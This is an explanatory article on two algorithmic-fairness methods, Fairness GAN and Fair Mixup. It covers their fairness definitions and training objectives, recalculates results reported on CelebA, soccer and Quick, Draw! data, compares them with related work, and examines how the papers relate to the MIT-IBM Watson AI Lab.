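# Fair Mixup and Fairness GAN: algorithmic fairness research around the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab

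## What problem do the two methods address, and whose work are they?

Fairness GAN and Fair Mixup are methods for reducing differences in how a machine-learning classifier treats groups of people. A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new cases into categories, such as loan applications to approve or refuse. Both methods belong to algorithmic fairness, the field that measures such differences and tries to reduce them.

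*Fairness GAN* (Sattigeri, Hoffman and colleagues, 2018) produces a less biased copy of an image dataset using a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks in which one makes synthetic data while the other learns to tell it from real data. *Fair Mixup* (Chuang and Mroueh, 2021) keeps the dataset and changes how a classifier is trained. It uses mixup, which means training on weighted averages of pairs of examples, to blend members of two groups, and it penalises the classifier if its average prediction shifts much as the blend moves from one group to the other. Five of the papers' six authors worked at IBM and the sixth at MIT, and the two institutions have run a joint AI laboratory since 2017. It is not entirely clear whether either paper counts as that laboratory's work.

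### How a classifier comes to treat groups unequally

Suppose a bank trains a classifier on its old loan files. Training adjusts the classifier until its outputs match the recorded decisions as often as possible. If loan officers used to turn down women whose finances matched those of approved men, a classifier that marks women down will match the files more often than one that doesn't, so training will push the classifier toward marking women down even if nobody intends it. Deleting the gender column may not help much, because occupation, working hours and other columns can carry some of the same information, and it isn't an option with photographs, which have no such column.

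The skew can also appear in labels unrelated to loans or jobs. One of Chuang and Mroueh's datasets consists of online comments, some labeled "toxic". That label applies to 18.8% of comments mentioning Black identity and 6.4% of those mentioning Asian identity. A classifier can lower its training error by treating the mention of a group as evidence of toxicity, and it may then flag harmless comments more often when they are about one group than the other.

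Sattigeri and colleagues worry most about allocative harm, where a group loses out on jobs, loans or parole. They warn that existing systems for automated essay scoring, job screening from voice and video, and sports refereeing from wearable sensors could repeat old discrimination on a larger scale. They object that earlier methods for removing bias from a dataset worked on tables with relatively few columns. An image has thousands of pixel values, and editing them one by one is unlikely to leave a realistic picture.

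Chuang and Mroueh address a different problem. Adding a fairness requirement to training can shrink the gap between groups on the training data, but the gap can reappear when the classifier is applied to new people. This can happen because the gap is estimated from a finite sample, and a flexible model can fit the peculiarities of that sample. Their goal is fairness that carries over to new data.

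### What counts as equal treatment

The sensitive attribute, which Sattigeri and colleagues call the "protected attribute", is the group label across which researchers measure fairness. Researchers define equality across groups in several incompatible ways, and an invented example shows how they differ. Suppose that 100 people from each of two groups, Blue and Green, apply for a loan, and that the bank knows who could repay.

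| | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Could repay, approved | 54 | 18 |
| Could repay, refused | 6 | 2 |
| Could not repay, approved | 12 | 16 |
| Could not repay, refused | 28 | 64 |
| **Selection rate** (approved, out of all 100) | 66% | 34% |
| **Approval rate among those who could repay** | 90% | 90% |
| **Approval rate among those who could not** | 30% | 20% |
| **Error rate** (wrong decisions, out of all 100) | 18% | 18% |

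Demographic parity requires predictions to be independent of the sensitive attribute. If Ŷ is the prediction and A is the group, the condition is P(Ŷ | A = 0) = P(Ŷ | A = 1). For a yes-or-no decision, this means both groups must have the same selection rate, which is the share of a group that gets the favourable prediction. The bank doesn't meet this condition because its selection rates differ by 32 percentage points.

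Equality of opportunity compares groups only among people whose true label, Y, is favourable. These people must be equally likely to get the favourable prediction whichever group they belong to: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1). The bank meets this criterion because it approves 54 of the 60 Blue applicants who could repay and 18 of the 20 Green ones, which is 90% in both cases.

Equalized odds is stricter because it requires predictions to be independent of the group within both the favourable and the unfavourable true label. The bank fails this test because a Blue applicant who could not repay has a 30% chance of a loan, while a Green one has only a 20% chance.

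In the last row of the table, the bank makes 18 mistakes in each group, so the error-rate gap is zero, yet a Blue applicant is nearly twice as likely to get a loan. This can happen because the mistakes differ in kind (6 wrongful refusals and 12 wrongful approvals for Blue, 2 and 16 for Green) and the groups differ in how many members could repay. A reader can therefore infer almost nothing about selection rates from equal error rates. This matters for Fairness GAN because, in the gender results that Sattigeri and colleagues report, the row labeled "Demographic Parity" gives 0.0447 for the classifier without debiasing, which is the error rate for women, 0.2196, minus the error rate for men, 0.1749.

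The choice between the definitions depends largely on how much one trusts the labels. A flawless classifier would approve 60 Blue and 20 Green applicants, which badly violates demographic parity. Chuang and Mroueh make the general objection that demographic parity can rule out the perfect predictor when the true label is correlated with the group. Equalized odds avoids this problem by conditioning on the label, but that assumes the labels are correct. If they are the decisions of prejudiced loan officers, a classifier can satisfy equalized odds by copying those decisions perfectly. Demographic parity does not have this weakness because it does not use the labels.

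Sattigeri and colleagues built versions of their method for demographic parity and for equality of opportunity, and left equalized odds for later. Chuang and Mroueh work with demographic parity and equalized odds, in a relaxed form that is easier to optimise. Their classifier f gives each person x a score between 0 and 1, and they compare average scores:

ΔDP(f) = | average of f(x) in group 0 − average of f(x) in group 1 |

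For equalized odds, they calculate the same difference separately for people with the favourable label and people with the unfavourable one, then add the two. They point out in an appendix that the relaxation can miss unequal selection rates. If 60% of one group score 1 and the rest score 0, while everybody in the other group scores 0.6, the averages match and ΔDP is zero. But a cut-off of 0.5 selects 60% of the first group and all of the second. As a check, they also report the gap in selection rates averaged over several cut-offs.

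### Before, during or after training

Sattigeri and colleagues group remedies by when they act. Pre-processing changes the training data, in-processing changes the objective that training minimises, and post-processing changes the finished model's outputs. The bank in the example could rewrite its loan files before training, add a penalty for unequal treatment to the training objective, or keep the model unchanged and lower the cut-off score for Green applicants.

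That last option requires knowing each applicant's group when making the decision, which may be a legal problem. Sattigeri and colleagues describe the debate as unsettled, citing one work for the claim that the law often prohibits decision rules that depend on group membership, and another that disputes the premise. They use the sensitive attribute only during training, but note that their approach could also use it afterwards.

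Fairness GAN is a pre-processing method that produces a new dataset of images and outcomes. It is attractive because its users can release that dataset for others to train any model on. Earlier adversarial methods also tried to remove group information, but they turned the data into an abstract internal representation. Sattigeri and colleagues object that this makes the transformation less transparent and limits what others can do with the data.

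Fair Mixup belongs to in-processing, even though Chuang and Mroueh call it a "data augmentation strategy", a phrase that suggests a change to the data. The blended examples never join the dataset as extra labelled cases. They serve only to compute a penalty, which enters the objective like this:

minimise: classification loss + λ × fairness penalty

The number λ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for fairness. The simplest version, gap regularization, uses the measured gap ΔDP as the penalty, and Chuang and Mroueh compare their own method with it and others. They cite a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, which says that optimising fairness during training can give the most useful classifier. The drawback is that whoever trains the model has to adopt the method, whereas someone who receives a debiased dataset doesn't need to know anything about fairness research.

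### CelebA and the "attractive" label

Both papers test their methods on CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces from the internet. Each image has labels for 40 binary attributes, such as baldness, glasses or a pointy nose. A professional labelling company supplied the labels. According to a description that Sattigeri and colleagues quote, 50 paid men and women aged 20 to 30, recruited in mainland China, did the labelling. The attributes include "male" and "attractive", and in both papers a classifier predicts whether a face is labelled "attractive".

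Chuang and Mroueh predict three CelebA labels, "attractive", "smiling" and "wavy hair", with gender as the sensitive attribute. They chose these because one gender has more positive examples of each. Men make up 22.7% of the faces labeled "attractive", 34.6% of the smiling ones and 18.36% of those with wavy hair. Sattigeri and colleagues predict only "attractive", once with gender as the sensitive attribute and once with skin tone. CelebA has no skin-tone label, so they rated one picture of each of the 10,177 celebrities on the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-step classification of skin types, split the scale in the middle, and copied the resulting label to each celebrity's other pictures.

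Both teams express misgivings about their experiments. Sattigeri and colleagues concede that the attribute "certainly has shortcomings" and refer to another work for specific concerns. They defend using it on the grounds that the image datasets commonly used in GAN research have no other label that records a human judgement of quality rather than a description. They then treat it as an allocative decision, comparable to hiring someone. Chuang and Mroueh are blunter. In a footnote, they call the experiment an illustrative example and say that classifiers of such subjective attributes "are not ethical".

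The label "attractive" has no objective basis beyond the opinions of a small and rather uniform set of raters. Equality of opportunity on this task means that the classifier agrees with the raters equally often about the women and the men they found attractive. Results on this task can show whether a technique changes the metrics as intended, but they are much weaker evidence about hiring or lending, where the harm from a wrong decision does not depend on a rater's opinion.

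### IBM, MIT and their joint laboratory

Fairness GAN is by Prasanna Sattigeri, Samuel Hoffman, Vijil Chenthamarakshan and Kush Varshney, who list IBM Research in Yorktown Heights, New York, as their only affiliation. Their journal version, *Fairness GAN* (2019), appeared in the *IBM Journal of Research and Development*. Fair Mixup, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2021, is by Ching-Yao Chuang of CSAIL, MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, and Youssef Mroueh of IBM Research AI. According to a footnote, Chuang did the work during an internship at IBM Research AI. Neither paper's title page mentions the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab.

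The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab opened on MIT's campus in 2017 with money from IBM, according to IBM Research's *IBM charts a new research path with MIT*. Its directors describe its purpose in the lab's *Annual Report* (2022) as advancing AI, studying its economic and ethical effects on society, and turning research into applications. They counted more than 80 collaborations at the time. By 2026 the lab's total since its founding had passed 210 projects and 1,500 peer-reviewed articles, according to StorageReview's *The MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab expands scope to quantum AI and algorithms*.

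The lab's name changed on April 29, 2026, when MIT and IBM jointly announced the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab. They described it as a new lab that had evolved from the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, with quantum computing added to its scope (MIT Schwarzman College of Computing, *The MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab launches to shape the future of AI*, 2026).

The lab supports research on fairness. Irene Ko, a former MIT doctoral student now at IBM, told Hinkel (2026), in *From MIT to IBM, expediting AI and quantum deployment*, that it had funded her work on trustworthy AI from the first day of her PhD. But the lab's own web pages do not list either of the two papers as its work. The MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab's *Conferences* page lists several hundred items, including *Individually Fair Ranking*, *Fairness Reprogramming* and other fairness papers, but not Fair Mixup, which was a conference paper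 and would have fitted there. Fairness GAN is also missing, which is less surprising because it was published in a journal. Neither paper is on the lab's *AI Fairness* page, but this is weak evidence because that page also omits fairness papers that are on the conference list.

The evidence for Sattigeri is slightly better. The lab's profile page, *Prasanna Sattigeri*, lists 16 publications with the lab, three of them on fairness, but Fairness GAN is not listed. In his *Curriculum Vitae* he mentions a joint project with MIT through the lab, but it is on learning with limited human supervision, domain generalization and transfer learning.

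The papers are connected to the lab through their authors. The lab's *Who we are* page lists both Sattigeri and Mroueh, and Sattigeri's home page gives the lab as one of his two affiliations. Mroueh's ties to MIT are older than the lab. He completed his doctorate at CSAIL in 2015 and joined IBM that April, according to the lab's *Youssef Mroueh* page. However, a place on a current staff list does not make a person's earlier papers the lab's work. On this evidence, Fairness GAN is an IBM Research paper and Fair Mixup is a collaboration between MIT and IBM. Any attribution to the lab rests on the wider partnership between MIT and IBM, not on the papers themselves.

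## How does Fairness GAN make a fairer dataset, and how well did it work?

Fairness GAN generates artificial images and attaches a decision to each, such as "attractive" or "not attractive". Its training weakens the link between those decisions and the group a person belongs to. Classifiers trained on the generated data showed smaller gaps between groups in some experiments and larger gaps in others, and made more errors in every experiment.

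### From a GAN to an auxiliary-classifier GAN

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the underlying technique in *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014). One of a GAN's two networks, the generator G, turns a list of random numbers, z, into an artificial image. The other, the discriminator D, receives a real or an artificial image and estimates the probability that it is real. Training alternates between them, improving the discriminator's estimates and then adjusting the generator so that its images get higher ones. Put as a formula, the discriminator maximises and the generator minimises:

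average of log D(x) over real images + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over generated images

In theory, a generator with enough capacity recovers the distribution of the real data, but in practice it can collapse and produce nearly the same image every time.

A plain GAN offers no control over what an image shows. A conditional GAN adds that control by feeding a class label, such as "daisy", to both networks (*Image Generation Models*, 2026). In *Conditional Image Synthesis with Auxiliary Classifier GANs*, Odena, Olah and Shlens (2016) instead gave the label only to the generator and trained the discriminator to predict it from the image. Their discriminator has two scores. L_S is the average log-probability it assigns to the correct source (real or generated), and L_C is the average log-probability it assigns to the correct class. The discriminator maximises L_S + L_C, while the generator maximises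 L_C − L_S. A recognisable daisy raises L_C, which is part of both objectives, so the networks compete only over the source.

### What Fairness GAN changes

Sattigeri and colleagues replace the class label with the group label, C. Their generator takes a group label c and noise z, and outputs an image X and a decision Y, written (X, Y) = G(c, z). The discriminator makes four estimates, and the generator's loss depends on all of them.

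| What the discriminator estimates | What lowers the generator's loss |
|---|---|
| Whether the pair (X, Y) is real | The pair passes for real |
| Whether the image X is real | The image passes for real |
| The group, from the image X | The group is recognisable |
| The group, from the decision Y | The group is not recognisable |

For the version that aims at demographic parity, the generator minimises:

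L(pair) + L(image) − L(group from X) + L(group from Y)

Each L is the average log-probability that the discriminator gives to the correct answer about generated examples. The minus sign makes the generator cooperate with the discriminator, as in an auxiliary-classifier GAN, so an image generated for the group "women" should look like a woman. The last term, which is the fairness term, has a plus sign, so there the generator competes with the discriminator.

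The version for equality of opportunity multiplies that last term by Y, so that it acts only where the generated decision is favourable:

L(pair) + L(image) − L(group from X) + Y × L(group from Y)

Equality of opportunity applies only loosely to a generated dataset, because it compares predictions with true labels, and each generated example has a single decision that cannot serve as both. Checking whether the criterion holds requires training a classifier on the generated data and testing it on other data.

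Another problem is that the fairness term, as defined in the paper, would on its own reward reversing the original bias more than removing it. The discriminator learns to predict the group from Y using real data only. In CelebA, women carry the "attractive" label more often than men, so the discriminator learns to associate "attractive" with women. A generator that labelled every man attractive and no woman would make the discriminator's predictions as wrong as possible, and would score better on this term than one whose decisions were independent of gender. The main restraint is the judgement of pairs, which penalises combinations of image and decision that are rare in the real data, but it is hard to predict how the two will balance.

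### Four datasets and one design

Two of the four experiments use CelebA, one with gender as the sensitive attribute and the other with skin tone. The third uses photographs of footballers in European leagues, again with skin tone as the sensitive attribute. The favourable outcome is a low card rate, at most 0.12 yellow and red cards per match. The fourth uses British and Canadian sketches of power outlets from Quick, Draw!, Google's collection of 50 million sketches. The sensitive attribute is the country, and the favourable outcome is that the drawing was recognised, which seems to have been done automatically. Sketches from Britain, where sockets have a different shape, were recognised less often.

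The soccer dataset has only 1,501 usable images, too few to teach a generator what faces look like. CelebA has many faces with skin-tone labels but no card records. The researchers therefore used both datasets for the two discriminator tasks that need no decision, judging whether an image is real and predicting the group from it. They used only the soccer images as real examples for the two tasks that involve the decision Y. This is a sensible use of unlabelled data that would suit other settings with many images but few recorded decisions.

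The team held out 30% of the real data for testing in the soccer experiment and 10% in the others. They trained one GAN for each fairness definition on the rest and generated a dataset with each. Then they trained three classifiers, one on the original training data and one on each generated dataset, and tested all three on the same held-out examples. Testing on real data is the right choice because a classifier would be used to make decisions about real people.

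### What happened to errors and gaps

The table below gives the overall error and the error-rate gap as Sattigeri and colleagues report them. The other two columns are calculated from their figures. The selection-rate gap does not appear in the paper. The opportunity gap is the difference between the two groups' reported false negative rates. A false negative is a person with the favourable label whom the classifier rejects.

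| Data used for training | Overall error | Error-rate gap (printed as "Demographic Parity") | Selection-rate gap (calculated) | Opportunity gap (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, gender: original | 20.2% | 0.0447 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Parity version | 29.1% | 0.0263 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Opportunity version | 26.6% | 0.0507 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| CelebA, skin tone: original | 19.5% | 0.0145 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
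| Parity version | 33.9% | 0.0136 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Opportunity version | 32.4% | 0.0197 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Soccer: original | 46.0% | 0.1072 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Parity version | 51.2% | 0.0633 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Opportunity version | 50.6% | 0.0604 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Quick, Draw!: original | 8.6% | 0.0587 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Parity version | 19.4% | 0.0639 | 0.11–0.13 | 0.06 |
| Opportunity version | 8.9% | 0.0563 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

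In the paper's results for gender in CelebA, both versions reduced the opportunity gap from 0.2908 to 0.2253. The starting figure doesn't match the paper's false negative rates, 0.4222 for men and 0.1213 for women, which differ by 0.3009, so the improvement was slightly larger than reported. The skin tone and soccer results have similar small mismatches.

The opportunity version narrowed the gap between men and women by making the classifier worse for both, but more so for women. The false negative rate, the share of people labelled attractive whom the classifier rejected, rose from 12% to 21% for women and from 42% to 44% for men. Skin tone followed the same pattern, with more wrongful rejections in both groups. Equality of opportunity measures only the gap between groups, so it does not distinguish this from an improvement for the disadvantaged group.

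The sketches gave the best result. The opportunity version more than halved the opportunity gap, from 0.0527 to 0.0237, and the classifier accepted a larger share of recognisable drawings from both countries. Overall error barely changed. But the classifier also accepted more bad drawings, especially British ones, where the rate rose from 26% to 42%. The parity version failed on the same data. Error more than doubled, and neither the printed parity figure nor the opportunity gap improved. Sattigeri and colleagues suspect that parity would have required distorting individual sketches too much.

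The soccer results are close to meaningless as a test of prediction. A photo of a player's face gives little information about how often they foul, as the researchers acknowledge. Based on the table's figures, predicting a high card rate for everyone would give an error of about 47%, barely worse than the classifier trained on the original data. Both debiased classifiers were wrong more than half the time. The parity version also raised the opportunity gap from almost nothing to 0.195, which the researchers report as a sign that fairness definitions can conflict.

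Sattigeri and colleagues also inspected the generated images by averaging them. The parity version gave men fuller lips, softer jawlines and bigger eyes. In the skin-tone experiment, the two groups' average faces became closer in colour, and under the opportunity version the average "dark, attractive" face came out slightly lighter than the "light, attractive" one. British and Canadian sockets also came to look more like each other. This is the transparency the researchers wanted, but part of what the images show is that darker skin has faded, and some users would reject the dataset for that reason.

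### The selection rates behind the parity figures

The paper's "Demographic Parity" row compares error rates, but its other rows contain enough to work out the selection rates. A group's error rate is a weighted average of its false negative rate and its false positive rate (the share of people with the unfavourable label whom the classifier selects), and the weight is the share p of the group with the favourable label. For women in CelebA, without debiasing:

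0.2196 = p × 0.1213 + (1 − p) × 0.4043, so p ≈ 0.653

selection rate = p × (1 − 0.1213) + (1 − p) × 0.4043 ≈ 0.714

The same steps give 0.214 for men, so the gap was about 0.50, more than ten times the printed 0.0447. After debiasing for parity, the rates were 0.714 for women and 0.325 for men, a gap of 0.39. We can check the calculation because all three classifiers were tested on the same images and should therefore imply the same p. They do, at about 65% for women and 25% for men. The one clear exception is the parity version on Quick, Draw!, where the printed rates are slightly inconsistent and the table above gives a range.

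The parity version reduced the true gender gap on CelebA, but most of the gap remained. Women's selection rate did not change, because the extra wrongful selections offset the extra wrongful rejections, although Sattigeri and colleagues remark that women's high false positive rate after debiasing means more favourable outcomes for them. The whole reduction came from selecting more men, and nearly all of the additional men were ones the raters had not labelled attractive.

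For soccer, one measure improved and the other worsened. The paper reports that parity improved "quite a lot", from 0.1072 to 0.0633, but the selection-rate gap rose from 0.03 to 0.20. Before debiasing, the classifier predicted a low card rate for 19% of darker-skinned players and 16% of lighter-skinned ones; afterwards, it did so for 13% and 33%. Darker-skinned players more often had low card rates in the test data, so the classifier now favoured lighter-skinned players. An objective that rewards reversal could produce this result. Chance could also have contributed, because the predictions were weak and the test set had only about 450 images, roughly 90 of them of darker-skinned players.

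These figures and calculations concern the version posted in May 2018, not the nine-page journal article that Sattigeri and colleagues published in 2019.

### Missing comparisons

Sattigeri and colleagues don't compare their method with any other. They explain that theirs is the first pre-processing method of its kind that can handle images and similar data. This reason isn't convincing, because Kamiran and Calders, whose 2012 paper they cite, had already proposed balancing the groups by giving some training examples more weight than others. Their method doesn't require editing pixels, and it works as well for photographs as for loan files.

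In most of these tests, Fairness GAN did not clearly beat a classifier that makes some of its decisions at random. Suppose we took the classifier trained on the original CelebA data and replaced a random 30% of its decisions with coin tosses. Its error would rise to 29.1%, the same as the parity version's, while its selection-rate gap would fall to 0.35 and its opportunity gap to 0.21, both lower than Fairness GAN achieved. Random decisions treat everyone alike, so adding them shrinks any gap. At the same error as the opportunity version, coin tossing does about as well on gender (an opportunity gap of 0.24 against 0.23), and on skin tone it beats both versions. The exception is the opportunity version on the sketches, where coin tossing with the same small increase in error would have left a gap of about 0.05.

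A second missing comparison is with a classifier trained on the output of an ordinary GAN with no fairness term. Without it, one can't tell how much of the lost accuracy comes from the fairness term and how much from training on generated images. The loss from generated images could be large. When Odena and colleagues ran a standard image classifier on generated images, it identified the intended class 10% of the time, against 81% for real images at the same resolution. Their task had 1,000 classes and was much harder than telling "attractive" from "not attractive", but the result shows that generated images of that period could lose a lot of information.

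### Why a fair dataset need not give a fair classifier

The fairness term concerns the link between Y and the group in the generated data, but a classifier trained on that data learns the link between X and Y and is then applied to real images. For example, a generated dataset could label half the women and half the men attractive, with the attractive faces of both sexes wearing make-up. Y would be independent of gender, as intended, but a classifier could learn that make-up means "attractive". It would then select far more women than men in real photographs, where far more women wear make-up.

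An experiment in *FairGAN* (Xu et al., 2018), by a separate team at the University of Arkansas, shows the same failure. It used the Adult census dataset of 48,842 people to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. One deliberately naive generator copied the real features and incomes but assigned gender at random, which left a gap between men and women of only 0.0025 in the generated data. A linear classifier trained on this data still had a selection-rate gap of 0.158 when tested on real people, compared with 0.178 for one trained on real data. The generated features carried traces of people's actual gender, and the classifier used them.

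FairGAN has one generator and two discriminators. The first discriminator distinguishes real records from generated ones. The second tries to identify the group from a generated record's features and decision together, and the generator learns to prevent this. FairGAN differs from Fairness GAN in two relevant ways. It removes group information from the features as well as the decision, whereas Fairness GAN's loss rewards images whose group is recognisable (even though the average faces converged in skin tone). And its second discriminator learns from generated records, so it could detect a reversed pattern as easily as the original one.

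A linear classifier trained on FairGAN's data had a gap of 0.046 on real people and an accuracy of 82.2%, compared with 84.7% when trained on real data. Xu and Zhang also tested an ordinary GAN, which gave 83.6%, so roughly two-fifths of the small loss in accuracy came from using synthetic data at all. Across the five datasets they generated, the gap had a standard deviation of 0.042, almost as large as the gap itself. The design also can't guarantee fair results on real people, because their features remain linked to gender even if the generated features are not. Still, this is better evidence than there is for Fairness GAN, because the experiment measures selection rates directly and includes the necessary controls. It covers only tabular data, which is much easier to generate than faces.

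Both papers appeared in May 2018, and neither cites the other. Sattigeri and colleagues claim the first application of GANs to algorithmic fairness, while Xu and Zhang claim the first use of a GAN to generate fair data. Their claims are about equally strong if we set aside earlier adversarial methods, which did not produce realistic data. Fairness GAN's distinctive contribution is its use of images.

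Another way around the mismatch between generated and real images is to alter the real ones. Quadrianto, Sharmanska and Thomas (2018), in *Discovering Fair Representations in the Data Domain*, trained a network that translates each photograph into a fairer version of itself, including the photographs to be classified. They point out that Fairness GAN's images don't correspond to particular originals, so they can show what changed in the dataset but not what changed for one person. On CelebA's "attractive" label, their best setting for images cut the opportunity gap between women and men from 33.8 to 18.7 percentage points, while accuracy fell only from 80.6% to 80.2%. The disadvantaged group did gain here, as the share of attractive-labelled men whom the classifier recognised rose from 57% to 66%, but the share for women fell from 91% to 84%. Sattigeri and colleagues used a different data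 split and classifier, so the results aren't exactly comparable, but the difference in lost accuracy is large. When Quadrianto and colleagues applied the method to CelebA's written attributes instead of its pixels, it worked mainly by adding lipstick and heavy make-up to men's attributes.

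## How does Fair Mixup work, and what did its authors find?

Fair Mixup blends examples from two groups and penalises every change in the classifier's average score as the blend moves from one group to the other. In Chuang and Mroueh's tests on new data, this gave a better trade-off between accuracy and demographic parity than penalising the gap between the groups directly. The advantage was less consistent for equalized odds.

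### A gap can close in training and reopen on new data

Gap regularization, which penalises the measured difference in average scores between groups (ΔDP), can overfit the training sample. Suppose the training data include 200 women, whose average score is 0.05 below the men's. A flexible network can close that gap by using quirks in ten women's records to raise their scores from 0 to 1. Women outside the training data won't share those quirks, so the gap will return.

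Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, warned that a classifier which meets a fairness constraint on its training data will probably violate it slightly on test data. They propose using one dataset to fit the model and another to set the weight of the fairness penalty. There are only a few penalty weights, so they are much less prone to overfitting than a network's many parameters. Chuang and Mroueh cite this paper when they describe the problem, but argue that such methods could be hard to scale to complex models. They don't compare Fair Mixup with the two-dataset method in their tests.

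More recent evidence suggests the problem can be serious. In *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary training with three fairness regularizers on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend, with gender as the sensitive attribute. All four produced less fair results on test data than on training data, especially when training data was scarce, and in some cases a regularizer doubled the discrepancy. Laakom and colleagues also proved an upper bound on the discrepancy for demographic parity, which is looser when one group is small. It includes the term 1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2), where n₀ and n₁ are the group sizes. This term is nearly three times as large for groups of 900 and 100 as for two groups of 500.

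### From mixup to a path between groups

Mixup was originally a way to improve accuracy. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, trained networks on blends of random pairs of examples, and blended the labels in the same proportion as the inputs:

blended input = t × first input + (1 − t) × second input

blended label = t × first label + (1 − t) × second label

With t = 0.7, mixup averages the pixels of a cat picture and a dog picture 70/30 and labels the result 70% cat and 30% dog. The team drew t at random from a Beta(α, α) distribution, which for α = 1 makes every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. They wanted predictions to change steadily between training examples. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, mixup cut one network's error from 5.6% to 4.2%.

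Fair Mixup uses the same blending for a different purpose. Each pair consists of one person from each group, and the blends have no labels. If x₀ belongs to group 0 and x₁ to group 1, the blend (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁ starts as x₀ at t = 0 and ends as x₁ at t = 1. Let μ(t) be the classifier's average score over all such pairs at a given t. Then μ(0) is the average score of group 0 and μ(1) that of group 1. The change from one to the other is the sum of all the small changes on the way, so

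ΔDP = |μ(1) − μ(0)| = |∫₀¹ μ′(t) dt|

where μ′(t) is the slope of μ at t. So far this only restates the gap. The new step is to move the absolute value inside the integral:

R = ∫₀¹ |μ′(t)| dt

Rises and falls cancel in the first formula but add up in the second, so R is the total distance the average score travels. That distance can't be shorter than the distance from start to end, so R is never smaller than ΔDP. The two are equal when μ only rises or only falls.

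For example, suppose μ starts at 0.40, rises to 0.70 and falls to 0.45. The gap between the endpoints is 0.05, so gap regularization would treat this classifier as nearly fair. But the penalty R is 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55, so Fair Mixup would keep flattening the curve.

The network that singled out ten women shows why this might help with new people. Its gap on the training data is zero, but blending those women even slightly with men would blur their quirks, and their scores would fall back. The average score would then drop by about 0.05 just after the women's end of the path and rise by 0.05 on the way to the men's end, giving a penalty of about 0.10. In more abstract terms, Chuang and Mroueh say that smoothness along the path is a stronger prior on the model than a small gap.

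The penalty R still measures group fairness. The absolute value applies to the average over pairs, so R is zero if the score rises by 0.3 for half the pairs and falls by 0.3 for the other half at the same points on the path.

### Calculating the penalty

A developer can calculate the slope without drawing the whole curve. By the chain rule,

R = ∫₀¹ | average over pairs of ∇f(blend) · (x₁ − x₀) | dt

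Here ∇f is the gradient, a list of how fast the score changes as each input changes. Imagine an income classifier whose score rises by 0.01 for each extra weekly working hour at some blended point. If the man in the pair works ten hours more than the woman, this input contributes 0.1 to the slope. Adding up the contributions of all the inputs gives the slope for the pair. (Chuang and Mroueh write the blend in the opposite direction, which makes no difference to R.)

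The formula also implies that Fair Mixup adds nothing when the classifier is linear in its inputs, f(x) = w·x + b. The gradient is then w everywhere, so the slope at every t is w times the difference between the groups' average inputs, and R equals ΔDP. Any difference between the two methods must therefore come from nonlinearity, such as the hidden layers of a neural network or the final step that squeezes scores into the range from 0 to 1.

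Blending raw inputs has an obvious weakness with photographs, because the average of two faces looks like a double exposure. Verma, Lamb and colleagues (2018), in *Manifold Mixup*, had already shown that blending a network's internal features can work better than blending its inputs. On CIFAR-10, their best result with one network was an error of 2.95%, against 3.82% for blended inputs and 4.83% for no mixup. Chuang and Mroueh adopt the idea by splitting the classifier into an encoder g, which turns an input into features, and a predictor f, which turns features into a score:

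R = ∫₀¹ | average over pairs of ∇f(blended features) · (g(x₁) − g(x₀)) | dt

The ends of this path still represent real people, so R is still at least as large as the gap. Fair Mixup suggests using generative models in future work to produce more realistic blends.

For equalized odds, Fair Mixup calculates R twice, once for pairs of people who both have the favourable label and once for pairs who both have the unfavourable one, and adds the results.

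One training step for demographic parity then goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch with equal numbers from both groups. On the Adult census data, this means 500 women and 500 men.
2. Calculate the ordinary classification loss on these real examples and their labels.
3. Draw one value of t, pair the members of one group with members of the other, and blend every pair using that t.
4. Multiply the gradient at each blend by the difference between the paired examples, average over the pairs, and take the absolute value.
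5. Multiply the result by λ, add it to the classification loss, and adjust the network's weights.

A single t per batch can stand in for the integral because the values drawn over many batches cover the whole path. Chuang and Mroueh report that this works well and saves computation. Each step still takes more computation than in gap regularization, because adjusting the weights requires differentiating an expression that already contains a derivative. For equalized odds, the Adult batch contains 250 people from each combination of gender and true label.

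Halevy, Hou and Badrinath (2024) varied parts of this method when they retested it in *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All*. They tested for multicalibration, which means that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies in many groups.

### What the two propositions prove

Chuang and Mroueh also solve a simplified problem exactly. The score is f(x) = v·Φ(x), where Φ is a fixed set of features and v holds their weights. They use a linear classification loss, square both fairness penalties, and add a term that keeps the weights small. The vector δ is the average features of positive examples minus those of negative ones. The vector d is the average features of group 0 minus those of group 1. With no fairness penalty, the best weights point along δ, the direction that separates the labels.

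Proposition 2 gives the best weights under gap regularization, and Proposition 3 gives them under Fair Mixup:

gap regularization: v = (λ₁ddᵀ + λ₂I)⁻¹ δ

Fair Mixup: v = (λ₁D + λ₂I)⁻¹ δ, where D = ∫₀¹ m′(t)m′(t)ᵀ dt

The number λ₁ sets the strength of the fairness penalty, and λ₂ sets the strength of the term that keeps the weights small. I is the identity matrix, and m′(t) is the rate at which the blends' average features change at t. Gap regularization takes the direction that separates the labels and removes part of its component along d, the single direction that separates the groups. A stronger penalty removes more of it. Fair Mixup reduces the weight on every direction in which the average features move at any point on the path, even if they later return to where they began.

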